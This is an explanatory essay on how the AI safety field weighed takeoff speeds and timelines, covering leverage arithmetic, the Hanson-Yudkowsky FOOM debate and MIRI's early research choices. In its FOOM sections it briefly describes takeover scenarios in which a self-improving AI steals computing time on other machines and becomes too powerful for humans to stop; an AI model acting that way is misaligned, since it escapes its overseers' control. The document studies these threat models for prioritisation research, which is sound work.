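# Episodes where AI safety priorities underweighted scenarios that later materialized

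## What it means for a priority to have been wrong

The AI safety field consists of the researchers, organisations and funders whose stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence. For most of the field's history, the technology they worried about did not exist, so they had to guess what it would look like. Their guesses take the form of scenarios, which describe how advanced AI might arrive and cause harm in enough detail to guide what to work on. The field has never had the people or money to prepare for every scenario, and on several occasions it gave little effort to one that later happened.

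Four cases come up often. Capable AI came from scaled-up language models, which learn by predicting text, while much early safety research focused on other kinds of system. Governments became able to regulate the chips and data centres that AI training requires. They also became active in AI development, though many in the field had expected them to notice late or do little. People began using AI to do deliberate harm on a large scale.

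A sensible plan can still leave people unprepared for what happens, so it is hard to judge whether each of these episodes was a mistake.

### Work that helps in only one future

Some safety work is useful whatever happens, but much of it is useful mainly in particular scenarios. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, compares futures in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans that rely on existing techniques are most useful if the date is 2027. Recruiting school and university students and helping a safety research community grow in China both take years to produce results, so they are much more useful if the date is late. But people who hurry to prepare for 2027 also build a research community that could turn to other problems if AI hasn't taken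 over AI research by then.

Scenarios differ in the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing in 2014 for the Global Priorities Project, called a takeoff fast if it lasted months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasted years or decades. They also noted that because nobody knew what form AI would take, any specific piece of early research might not help with the problem that eventually arrived.

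Scenarios also differ in where the harm comes from. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with AI, unlike misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims that nobody intended. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) define malicious use as undesirable behaviour that arises when "powerful or malicious actors" use AI for their chosen ends, which covers governments and companies as well as criminals.

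Efforts to prevent one scenario can make another worse. Jha and colleagues give the example of work to stop language models from inventing facts. Someone worried about misinformation will welcome it, while someone worried about an AI takeover may object that it makes a potentially hostile system more competent. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) finds a similar tension between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a malicious user. The paper adds that techniques against misalignment may still be worth using, depending on the size of the two effects.

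### Probability times leverage

How should a small field divide its effort, then? One common approach starts from the probability of each scenario and its leverage, which is how much good one more unit of effort does if that scenario turns out to be the real one. Multiplying them gives a basic rule:

$$\text{value of one more unit of effort} = \text{probability} \times \text{leverage}$$

The next unit of effort should go to the scenario with the largest product of probability and benefit from that effort. Leverage reasoning means giving a scenario more effort than its probability alone would justify, because effort would do more good there. Cotton-Barratt and Ord used this reasoning to argue for aiming safety research at a fast takeoff.

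The rule can favor preparing for the less likely scenario. Suppose a planner with 20 researchers to place thinks a slow takeoff is 80% likely and a fast one 20% likely. In the slow future, other people recognize the problem in time and supply the equivalent of 90 researchers. In the fast future they don't, and only 10 come from elsewhere. Suppose also that each doubling of the total number of researchers does the same amount of good, so that the leverage of one more is proportional to one divided by the number already at work. The planner's first researcher is then worth 0.8/90, or about 0.009, on the slow takeoff, and 0.2/10, or 0.02, on the fast one, which is more than twice as much. The two values become equal with 14 of the planner's researchers on the fast takeoff and 6 on the slow one, so the planner is right to assign 70% of them to a scenario with a 20% chance.

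This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that other people would supply 90 researchers in the slow future. If they would supply only 30, the same rule with the same probabilities assigns 2 people to the fast takeoff and 18 to the slow one. Neglectedness, meaning how little effort others will put into a scenario, is often treated as a sign of high leverage. It is also a forecast of other people's behavior, which can be just as wrong as a forecast about technology.

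Real applications look much like this, but with less certain numbers. In *Timelines to what?* (2026), Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, starts by estimating when the most important decisions about AI will be made. Using figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, he places 15% of their importance before 2029 and 40% after 2036. Levin then multiplies the early period by three, on the grounds that fewer people are working on the problem now and that today's companies and techniques are a better guide to that period. He divides the late period by three. After he rescales the weights to total 100%, the years before 2029 have 44% and the years after 2036 have 13%.

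Levin adapted the multipliers from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey, and he says they are "quite possibly" totally wrong. The shares depend heavily on them. Halving the early multiplier lowers that period's share from 44% to about 28%.

*What timelines to act on* (Delaney, 2026) gives reasons why people could have more leverage if advanced AI comes soon, and reasons why they could have more if it comes late. If it comes soon, few others will have had the chance to help, and it will probably resemble today's AI, which makes it easier to prepare for. If it comes late, the field's many junior members will have gained influence, and slow work such as international agreements will have had time to succeed. Delaney leans slightly towards acting on the early dates. He also observes that people have given far more attention to how likely different dates are than to how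 much leverage they would have in each case.

Forethought also considers how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover, a factor most such arguments leave out. Its two authors each scored this for the 2035 scenario, on a scale where 1 is a near-best future, and gave 0.27 and 0.068. Both ranked 2035 above the earlier and later dates, but they warn that their ranking could easily have been different if they had made the estimates on another day. They add that a large enough difference in likelihood can outweigh a difference in leverage.

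Leverage isn't inherently a reason to prioritize exotic futures, because it can also come from what researchers are able to study. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*. Two of them wanted the field to focus on human-level AI built by current methods, regardless of how likely it was. They argued that researchers can study today's language models but not a system from a future paradigm.

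### Three errors that look alike afterwards

If the slow takeoff happens, the planner will have assigned 14 of the 20 researchers to a scenario that did not occur, and a critic will call that a blunder.

The priority may have been a mistake. The planner may have misjudged the probability. If the evidence supported only a 5% chance of a fast takeoff, the rule would have assigned nobody to it. Or the planner may have misjudged the leverage, and should have expected 30 outside researchers in the slow future instead of 90. But the planner may also have judged both correctly and lost a good bet. The planner gave the slow future an 80% chance, so someone who applies the rule correctly will usually end up with most of the effort in the wrong place.

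People are bad at making this allowance. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the quality of the thinking behind decisions made under known odds. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome added 0.70 points to the rating. Students who were asked agreed that outcomes should not count. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, found the effect again.

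Outcomes are still some evidence, though. Baron and Hershey accept them as indirect evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, since a disaster makes it somewhat more likely that there were warning signs. They also accept them as evidence across a run of similar decisions. For example, someone who keeps drawing red cards from an unfamiliar deck should revise their view of the deck. Four surprises in the same field are therefore stronger evidence than one, but they should be discounted for hindsight and because critics pick the cases that came true.

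A wrong estimate of leverage is the hardest of these errors to establish. Once a slow takeoff is under way, we can count how many outsiders joined in, but we can't observe how much good those 14 researchers would have done in a fast takeoff.

That makes it possible to defend a priority after the fact, and people do. Some of the experts McLean interviewed faulted the field for having long treated government policy as a dead end. One reader, commenting on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, a post about those interviews, suggested that the technical focus was "rational and correct at the time". In this reader's view, the early members were so bad at politics that they would probably have failed and might have done damage, and policy work could wait for people who were better at it. This claim about leverage may be true, but it was made in 2024 and is not evidence that anybody reasoned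 that way when the choice was open.

### Tests for a case

The field underweighted a scenario if it gave the scenario less effort than the evidence available at the time justified. Showing this takes more evidence than showing that the scenario received little effort. Four questions apply to each case.

1. Did the field give the scenario little effort? The comparison is with what the same people spent on other scenarios. A scenario can fill a great many forum posts and still have almost nobody working on it.
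2. Did evidence at the time justify more? This has to rest on things people could have seen then, such as published results, spending or draft laws.
3. Did the scenario occur, and how fully? Some scenarios come about in part, or in a milder form than the one people had described.
4. Did people give leverage as a reason for passing it over? They may simply have thought it unlikely, or lacked the skills for it, or never considered it. Leverage reasoning can only take the blame where somebody relied on it.

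The question about evidence is the hardest to answer. Forecasters normally start from a base rate, which is how often an event has occurred in similar past cases. But *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* points out that many questions about AI catastrophe have no clear set of similar cases. It is therefore hard to show that someone who gave a scenario a 5% chance ten years ago was wrong just because it happened. A critic has a better case against someone who kept the estimate at 5% as specific evidence for the scenario accumulated.

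### What can show past priorities

Budgets are the most concrete record of priorities, because money spent on one thing can't be spent on another. Even now, they have large gaps. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $409 million in 2025 and reports that Coefficient is allocating about $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. Coefficient's public grants database omits a $160 million grant announced in July 2026 and another of more than $70 million. Budgets also list spending by recipient or topic, seldom by scenario, and leave out the unpaid thinking that made up much of the field's early work.

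Research agendas show people's assumptions more directly, because people who propose a line of work usually explain what kind of AI it is for. But a group can publish an agenda and then work on something else. Labels don't help much either, because a grant or an agenda for "alignment" might have any of several aims. Jha and colleagues count at least three that go by the name "AI alignment": making a system do its task reliably, keeping it from harming society, and preventing a takeover.

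Forum debates are the best place to find out whether anyone appealed to leverage, because they are dated and give reasons. But they overrepresent people who like to write, and they show what people argued for rather than what they worked on. Ord ran into this problem in *Broad timelines* (2026). He describes giving early AI somewhat more effort than "the raw probabilities would warrant" as hedging, and he suspects that the field may have gone further and begun to bet on early AI. He sees many more calls for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but he isn't sure how much this shows, because the full portfolio of work is hard to know. In the same year, Delaney was still suggesting that someone work out how much effort goes towards each timeline.

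Surveys capture opinion more evenly, but usually not opinion about priorities. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* collected answers from 75 of the 135 researchers it approached in 2020. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. The median estimates were between 10% and 12.5% for the five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios", and individuals disagreed widely. The survey did not cover how much effort each scenario deserved, so a researcher who gave one of them 10% might have wanted half the field to work on it.

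Interviews can recover views that were never written down, and McLean found that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversation. But people interviewed in 2023 about choices made in 2015 know how things turned out. McLean's counts are minimums, because when he reports that three people raised a point, the other fourteen may have agreed, disagreed or never discussed it. Many respondents criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's most influential early organisations, but nobody from it was available to take part.

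## The expectation of a sudden takeoff from a small project, 2008 to 2013

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) early reasoning is on record because its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued for it in public. In late 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether an AI could improve itself very quickly in a long series of blog posts. They debated this again in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. MIRI published both exchanges in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

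Both men expected machine intelligence to transform the world, probably within the century. They disagreed about whether one project would leave everyone else behind.

### One project or a whole economy

Yudkowsky predicted "a fast, local increase in capability", which he called FOOM. Within weeks or hours, a single AI would become far smarter than anything else around and able to produce technology that would take humans decades. He later said his argument would still hold if FOOM took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

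Hanson's alternative was fast by ordinary standards. He thought the first machine intelligences might well be emulations, detailed copies of human brains running as software, and he guessed that each doubling of the economy would then take between a week and a month. He expected many firms and machines to share in that growth, with no single one taking over. The two men therefore disagreed more about how local the change would be than about whether it would be fast.

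Yudkowsky's case for speed starts from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI better. He compared it to a bond. If the owner spends the interest each year, the total received grows in a straight line. If the owner reinvests it, growth depends on what has already accumulated:

$$y = mt \quad\text{becomes}\quad \frac{dy}{dt} = my, \quad\text{so}\quad y = e^{mt}$$

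Human progress already has a loop of this kind, since knowledge helps people find more knowledge, but the brains doing the work have stayed roughly the same. An AI that rewrote its own thinking algorithms would also improve its ability to do research, so Yudkowsky expected its progress to accelerate much more sharply. He admitted that the loop can also die out. A compiler that optimizes its own code gets faster once and then stops improving. Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and stalled. He thought steady growth between these extremes was very unlikely, because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

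Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to put the question in a form that evidence could settle. He borrowed *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because some neutrons emerged after a delay. If all of them had emerged immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same *k*.

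For AI, *k* stands for the return on intelligence invested in making more intelligence. The report describes three cases:

- **Fizzle**, with *k* below 1. If returns grow only as the logarithm of effort, an AI that invests 1,000 units of work gains about 6.908 units. Reinvesting that gain raises the figure to only about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- **Combustion**, with *k* slightly above 1. AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it.
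- **Explosion**, with *k* well above 1 and quick returns. The AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals time on other computers, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky argued for the third case partly from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not seem to become drastically harder to find. The mathematics did not persuade Hanson. He said that in a real economy dozens of factors speed each other up, yet the economy as a whole still usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. He argued that anyone could get explosive growth in a model by picking two of those factors and leaving out diminishing returns.

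### Why one project would pull ahead

An explosion could still carry a whole industry upward together. To get from there to a single winner, Yudkowsky needed three more premises.

Yudkowsky thought that AI depended on algorithms much more than on hardware. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the human brain. Yudkowsky suspected that Moravec had overstated the hardware required. He guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on an ordinary 2008 desktop, or "maybe even a desktop computer from 1996", though he called this "a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it". He reasoned that evolution had produced a badly designed brain, and that neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, while a 2008 processor ran at two billion cycles a second.

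If he was right, people already had the hardware for human-level AI on their desks and lacked only the right program. Finding that program could cause a very sudden jump. A second jump could follow, because an AI that had started to improve itself could spread to thousands of other machines.

He also thought AI designs were too different to share improvements. The systems he saw at conferences had so little in common that he found it hard to imagine any two trading what they had learned. He thought even two AIs running the same code would form their own concepts on first seeing an apple, and their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". An AI's improvements to itself would therefore stay with it and compound. Hanson replied that, historically, new inventions come in a confusing variety of styles and then settle on a standard, which makes it easier for competitors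 to copy one another.

The last premise was that a small team could get far ahead. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky described the scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a few programmers combine published research with some deep insights of their own and build an AI that can reprogram itself. Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and he understood much of what was coming, but his team did not take over anything. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

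Hanson also calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's power, would multiply that power by about a million. He thought taking over the world from a weak start would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, so a million was "nowhere near enough". Yudkowsky thought this misdescribed his scenario, in which people would first spend years bringing the AI to a critical point. From there, it would need two to six orders of magnitude of growth to reach advanced nanotechnology.

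Yudkowsky allowed that programmers with only partial insight might build a system that did many tasks well but could not redesign itself, then improve it fairly smoothly to average human ability, perhaps because it was already using huge amounts of hardware. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree if it happened. Language models developed in roughly this way up to the early 2020s. He ruled out such a system continuing smoothly past the smartest humans without an intelligence explosion, and people were still arguing over that part of the forecast in 2025 and 2026.

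### The score in 2023

A forum post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), scored the two men's predictions in the book. Its author used only the book to avoid selecting either man's best or worst moments. The post covers only predictions on which strong evidence had arrived in the 15 years since the debate, and mostly those that appeared more than once in the text. For each prediction, the author considered whose view would have left a believer more surprised by what followed. The author acknowledged skimming parts of the book that seemed irrelevant and said they might have missed something.

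| Prediction, with Yudkowsky in favor and Hanson against | Call | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky | Modern AI surpassed it without using it |
| AI will come before brain emulation | Yudkowsky, by a little | Emulation looked as distant as in 2008, but both men had been very unsure about dates |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Developers routinely reuse and combine trained networks |
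| Improvements in one project will not help others much | Hanson | Most of the field adopted similar networks, so a better design helps with speech, images and text alike |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Rapid growth in computing power drove progress after 2012 |
| Human knowledge matters little if the design is right | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero mastered the game of Go without human games, but GPT-4 learned from a vast amount of human writing |
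| Simple designs will work across many domains | No call | Yudkowsky probably did not make this prediction in the debate |

The author concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. Depending on how a reader weighs the topics, the result could range from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

That verdict understates how badly Yudkowsky's scenario fared. He won two points about which technologies would succeed, but clearly lost three about hardware and sharing, which were two of the three premises that were supposed to let one project get ahead of the rest of the world. The third premise, that a few big insights drive progress rather than many small ones, also did poorly. The post leaves the question open but leans towards Hanson, citing a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways.

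In the comments, readers disputed several of these judgments. On sharing, some pointed out that companies usually train new language models from scratch, and that nobody could simply transfer knowledge from one to another. Others replied that engineers can merge two networks by averaging their weights, though only if the networks started from the same point and shared their early training. That restriction looks like Yudkowsky's example of the apple. Another reader thought Yudkowsky had meant improvements an AI makes to its own ways of thinking, which a better network design for everyone does not test. These are reasonable objections to the score, but rival developers did copy one another's designs, which made it harder for any one of them to get far ahead.

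The argument over hardware was closer than the table suggests. One reader thought that sending today's research papers back to 2008 would speed up AI more than sending back today's chips, because working out how to use so much computing power was itself an advance in algorithms. The post's author replied that, by one estimate, better algorithms had made training 44 times more efficient between 2012 and 2020, while the computing power used in a training run had grown more than 10,000-fold. Some other readers argued that the 44-fold estimate was too high, while others argued that algorithms and computing power had contributed about equally in computer vision.

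None of this supports the claim that a 1996 desktop would be enough. Even an AI company that used comparatively little hardware in 2023 needed a machine that would have been the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2008. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that recent results came from huge amounts of computing power, but he attributed this to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers". If he is right, a cleverer designer might still need much less.

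### GPT-3 and the case for Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky thinks he was closer to the truth than Hanson on another question, whether a single AI system could handle many kinds of task. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, could write, translate and answer questions without being built separately for each task. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist" and had expected AI to need separate training for many narrow domains. Yudkowsky recalled arguing that humans can design cars without a special part of the brain for it. He said GPT-3 was simpler in design and more general than even he had argued, which put reality "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer".

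*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that searching the book for the words "car", "automobile" and "cortex" did not turn up the argument. The closest match was a claim that an AI able to do biology research about as well as a human would also have to be capable of learning many other jobs. This claim predicts that capable AI would be general, which is part of what Yudkowsky remembered, but it does not predict that the AI's design would be simple.

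Hanson's side of the debate supports Yudkowsky's complaint more than the scoring did. In December 2008 Hanson wrote that creating human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy". Anyone who believed that would have been very surprised by GPT-3. But Hanson's reason was that AI "just won't happen without a whole lot of content", and language models get their content from an enormous amount of human writing. He correctly expected AI to need a lot of content, but he was wrong about how it would get it, since he had admired Cyc, whose staff typed in facts by hand.

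Yudkowsky made a similar mistake the next day. He listed several ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. The first was to run the best available neural networks on a supercomputer as powerful as the brain. He didn't say that every method on the list must fail, but he presented the list as an example of bad thinking. Each man had dismissed part of the approach that later worked.

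One commenter on the 2023 post thought Yudkowsky had clearly done better on general designs and on how soon AI would come, and Hanson on computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their products to the world. This split fits the evidence better than naming an overall winner.

### The research that followed

In Yudkowsky's scenario, a small team could build a dangerous AI, but a small team could also prevent the disaster by building a safe one first. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, meant to be that team. Yudkowsky joked at Jane Street that it should have called itself the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". In 2006 it asked for money on its website to build a self-improving AI.

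Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that a self-improving AI might become too powerful for humans to stop, which could be disastrous if its goals differed from ours. In a sudden takeoff, nobody would have time to notice the problem and correct it. Yudkowsky concluded that the builders had to get the goals right before the AI started to improve itself, and that the goals then had to survive every change the AI made.

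Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that would hold through a billion successive self-modifications, and he did not think testing could provide it. Even if testing reduced the risk of a harmful change in goals to one in a billion for each modification, the chance of at least one such change over a billion modifications would be about 63%. He therefore wanted "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic" changes, and saw no other way to build what he called Friendly AI.

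This also affected the kinds of AI Yudkowsky was willing to work on. When an acquaintance praised neural networks for solving problems in ways nobody understood, he answered that a builder who doesn't know how an AI works cannot predict that it will do any good. So he had a safety reason for avoiding neural networks as well as doubts that they would succeed. The safety reason doesn't depend on whether they succeed, so their later success does not refute it.

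That left theoretical work. A proof about an AI's future behavior requires a precise account of what it means for an agent to reason well, pursue a goal and rewrite itself without losing that goal. Agent foundations grew out of this need. It is mathematical research on idealized reasoning agents, meant to apply whatever design advanced AI has. By 2008 Yudkowsky had also worked out a theory for Newcomb-like problems, which are decisions where someone may already have predicted the agent's choice. Decision theory became one of the main topics of agent foundations. MIRI also treated the speed of takeoff as a research topic. *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* (2013) presented Yudkowsky's report as explaining one of the open problems in MIRI's research program.

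The plan made sense for a team that expected to design the first powerful AI and understand every part of it. It was much less useful if large companies first built systems that they did not understand. Yudkowsky saw this danger, and his "default case" was an unfriendly AI built by researchers with shallow insights. His remedy was to build powerful AI before they did, using a better approach.

### Probability or leverage

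Yudkowsky worked on the sudden takeoff because he thought it was likely, so he did not need to argue that an improbable scenario deserved extra effort. He wrote that "we are likely to see" it, and he was tempted to say that history had already ruled out the gradual alternative. Haggstrom (2013), a mathematician who wrote about the book when it came out, also found that the two men differed drastically in how likely they thought each scenario was.

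Hanson himself made the argument from leverage. He told the audience at Jane Street that there was a small chance Yudkowsky was right and that "somebody ought to be working on that chance". He said he disputed only the probability. He had also noticed that Yudkowsky's work seemed so urgent partly because hardly anyone else believed in the danger. If most AI researchers had shared Yudkowsky's fears, he wrote in 2008, governments would probably have regulated AI as severely as nuclear technology.

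Hanson's argument justifies having a few people work on the problem, but not the confidence with which MIRI built its research around a single scenario. That confidence had little support even at the time. The hardware estimate was not based on numbers, and, according to Hanson, the vast majority of AI researchers and growth economists would have rejected growth as fast as Yudkowsky expected. There was also direct evidence against the view of hardware by 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition network, succeeded largely because graphics chips made it possible to train a much larger network.

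MIRI can fairly be criticized for preparing too little for the possibility that AI would come from large organizations with a great deal of hardware. Yudkowsky considered that possibility in the 2013 report. He found it "somewhat hard to analyze", because he expected AI to be mostly about algorithms, but said that he could not rule it out. It would be unfair to fault MIRI for not preparing for language models in 2008, since Hanson did not foresee them either.

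Near the end of the original debate, in December 2008, Hanson had raised the question of how to divide the effort. He approved of Yudkowsky working on the sudden takeoff scenario, but objected that if enough people overestimated its chances, other important scenarios would get too little attention.

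## The argument for preparing first for a fast takeoff, 2014 to 2017

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014), in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, argued that technical safety research should generally aim at a fast takeoff, because far fewer people would be able to help if one happened. This argument could persuade even people who agreed with Hanson that a fast takeoff was unlikely.

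They thought a slow takeoff would be safer. Researchers would have time to see what kind of AI they faced, which could make their work several times more valuable. Rival developers would have time to catch up, so power would be more likely to stay divided and the world would be less exposed to the failure of any single system. The danger would also be obvious to far more people, so the public might support safety work at least as strongly as work on climate change. The total amount of safety work could grow to "perhaps hundreds of times" what people had done before.

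One more researcher would make little difference to an effort that size, but would count for much more in a fast takeoff.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord added that the field had "internalised" this point and "sensibly focused" on fast takeoffs. Their testimony dates from the period, but it is weak evidence that leverage reasoning influenced the field's priorities. They mentioned how much attention the field gave to recursive self-improvement but quoted no one who had chosen the topic because of leverage. Yudkowsky had chosen it because he thought a fast takeoff was likely, and an outside observer could not have distinguished his choice from one based on leverage.

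### Research and strategy

Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised assuming a fast takeoff only for technical research. They called it "a mistake" to make the same assumption when choosing a strategy, because a strategy can change how likely a fast takeoff is.

Their example was neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. Some people in the field opposed it because its workings would be hard to understand and control, which would be especially bad in a fast takeoff. But an AI that is hard to understand might also be less able to redesign itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely.

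Some invented numbers show how this could reverse a decision. Suppose a transparent design has a 50% chance of leading to a fast takeoff and an opaque design has a 10% chance. A slow takeoff ends in disaster 10% of the time with either design. A fast one ends in disaster 40% of the time with the transparent design and 60% of the time with the opaque one. Someone who assumes a fast takeoff will choose the transparent design, but its overall risk of disaster is 25%, compared with 15% for the opaque one.

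Cotton-Barratt and Ord also warned that publicity about recursive self-improvement could encourage someone to build it. They were less sure that the field had given enough weight to making a slow takeoff more likely. Anyone who accepted this part of the essay had a reason to study how governments and companies could slow a takeoff, even while technical researchers prepared for a fast one.

### The break-even probability

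The earlier example of a planner with 20 researchers used the rule that each doubling of effort does the same amount of good. Cotton-Barratt explained in *Areas of endeavour* why this might be roughly true.

He imagined a field with many separate problems whose difficulty varies enormously. If people solve the easiest ones first, each new batch takes several times as much work as the last but is worth about the same. He modeled this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and with people working on all of them in parallel. Under the rule, raising the total effort from 200 units to 1,000 should cut the value of the next unit to a fifth, but in the spreadsheet it fell to about a quarter. He warned that the rule can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and AI safety was near its beginning in 2014.

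With this rule, it is possible to work out how likely a fast takeoff must be before it deserves the next unit of effort. Let *p* be its probability, and suppose that a slow takeoff attracts *R* times as much total work. Let *b* be the number of times more valuable early work is in the slow case because it builds a field or sets policy, and let *f* be the chance that research aimed at a fast takeoff fits the AI that people actually build. Work on the fast takeoff is the better choice when

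$$p \times f > (1-p) \times \frac{b}{R}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{b}{b + fR}$$

The values below are illustrative, with *R* set to 100 throughout.

| Assumptions | Arithmetic | Fast takeoff deserves the effort above |
|---|---|---|
| Early work is equally useful in both cases (*b* = 1, *f* = 1) | 1 / (1 + 100) | about 1% |
| Early work in the slow case is worth 20 times more (*b* = 20, *f* = 1) | 20 / (20 + 100) | about 17% |
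| Fast-takeoff work also has only a 10% chance of fitting (*b* = 20, *f* = 0.1) | 20 / (20 + 10) | about 67% |

With the numbers in the first row, almost anyone who took a fast takeoff seriously should have worked on it, while with those in the last row, only someone who thought it twice as likely as a slow one should have. The conclusion depends as much on the other two numbers as on whether safety work would grow a hundredfold, which nobody in 2014 could know.

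Ord had already given reasons to take both of them seriously in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay from July 2014. He thought that specific research done now could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that work to expand the field or improve its direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value. If *b* is his 10 instead of 20 and the chance of fit is 10%, the threshold is 50%. The 10% may be too low, because part of Ord's discount was for work that somebody else would eventually do with better tools, and a fast takeoff might leave no time for that. With *b* back at 20 and a 25% chance of fit, the threshold is 44%.

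The essay also describes someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later discover that another part of the problem, or policy to regulate AI research, mattered more. Ord wrote that nobody could blame her for not knowing everything, but that she had left herself "unnecessarily at the mercy of bad luck". He would still have supported some early research, mainly because it could help the field find its direction, gain academic credibility and attract people.

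Counting the value of field-building only in the slow case also confuses the speed of a takeoff with its date. In a survey of 174 experts that Ord cited, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. If a fast takeoff began then, people recruited in 2014 would have had 26 years to recruit others and develop better ideas. Field-building could then be worth 20 times as much as specific research in both the fast and slow cases, which would make it the better choice however likely a fast takeoff was.

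A reader of the 2014 essay also objected that the answer might depend on how difficult the safety problem was. If it was extremely difficult, a little extra work in a fast takeoff might achieve nothing. One reply was that this called for only a modest adjustment, because none of the arguments about difficulty was very robust. If the difficulty could be almost anything, a small effort had some chance of being just enough.

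### Early dates instead of fast takeoffs

The following year, Cotton-Barratt applied the same reasoning to when AI would arrive. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared AI that came within 20 years with AI that came in the 50 years after that. He multiplied three ratios:

$$\frac{\text{value of work on early AI}}{\text{value of work on late AI}} = \frac{p_{\text{early}}}{p_{\text{late}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{early}}}{n_{\text{late}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{late}}}{r_{\text{early}}}$$

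Here *p* is probability, *n* is how relevant today's work would be, and *r* is the total work people would do before they needed a solution. He collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which made work on early AI about 3.3 times as valuable as work on later AI, even though his colleagues thought early AI was much less likely.

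Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work done today mainly causes more work later. Under this assumption, the value of new work depends on how much people have already done on each problem, and the median answer was that they had done three times as much on late AI as on early AI. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on late AI came out about 50% more valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. Forethought made a similar allowance for growth in its 2026 estimates.

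The individual estimates varied so much that they could support almost any policy. Taking the lowest figure for each ratio in the first model makes early work about an eighth as valuable as late work, while taking the highest makes it 153 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one colleague's numbers to another's might reverse the conclusion. He leaned weakly towards more work on early AI and suggested separate efforts for the two cases, so that people would not forget either one.

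He also expected people to avoid early scenarios for the bad reason that work on them would probably look like a waste of time. Even if someone was right to give early AI a 1% chance, in most of the futures where it didn't come, people would look back and think the chance had been practically zero, so it is hard to ask anyone to spend 20 years preparing for it.

### The same premise and different conclusions

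*Strategic implications of AI scenarios* (Baumann, 2017) made the argument a second time in June 2017. Baumann agreed that a slow takeoff could bring safety work on the scale of the response to climate change. Customers or regulators would force companies to fix dangerous failures. The resources of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible and supplied much of the field's money and staff, would be small in comparison.

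But Baumann thought a slow takeoff was more likely, and he suggested that people could also address it through AI policy and by spreading altruistic values among AI researchers. He thought non-technical work of this kind was "somewhat neglected" among effective altruists. He was mildly skeptical that technical work on controlling a superintelligent AI was the best option, though he thought it reasonable. The post also appears on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing suffering.

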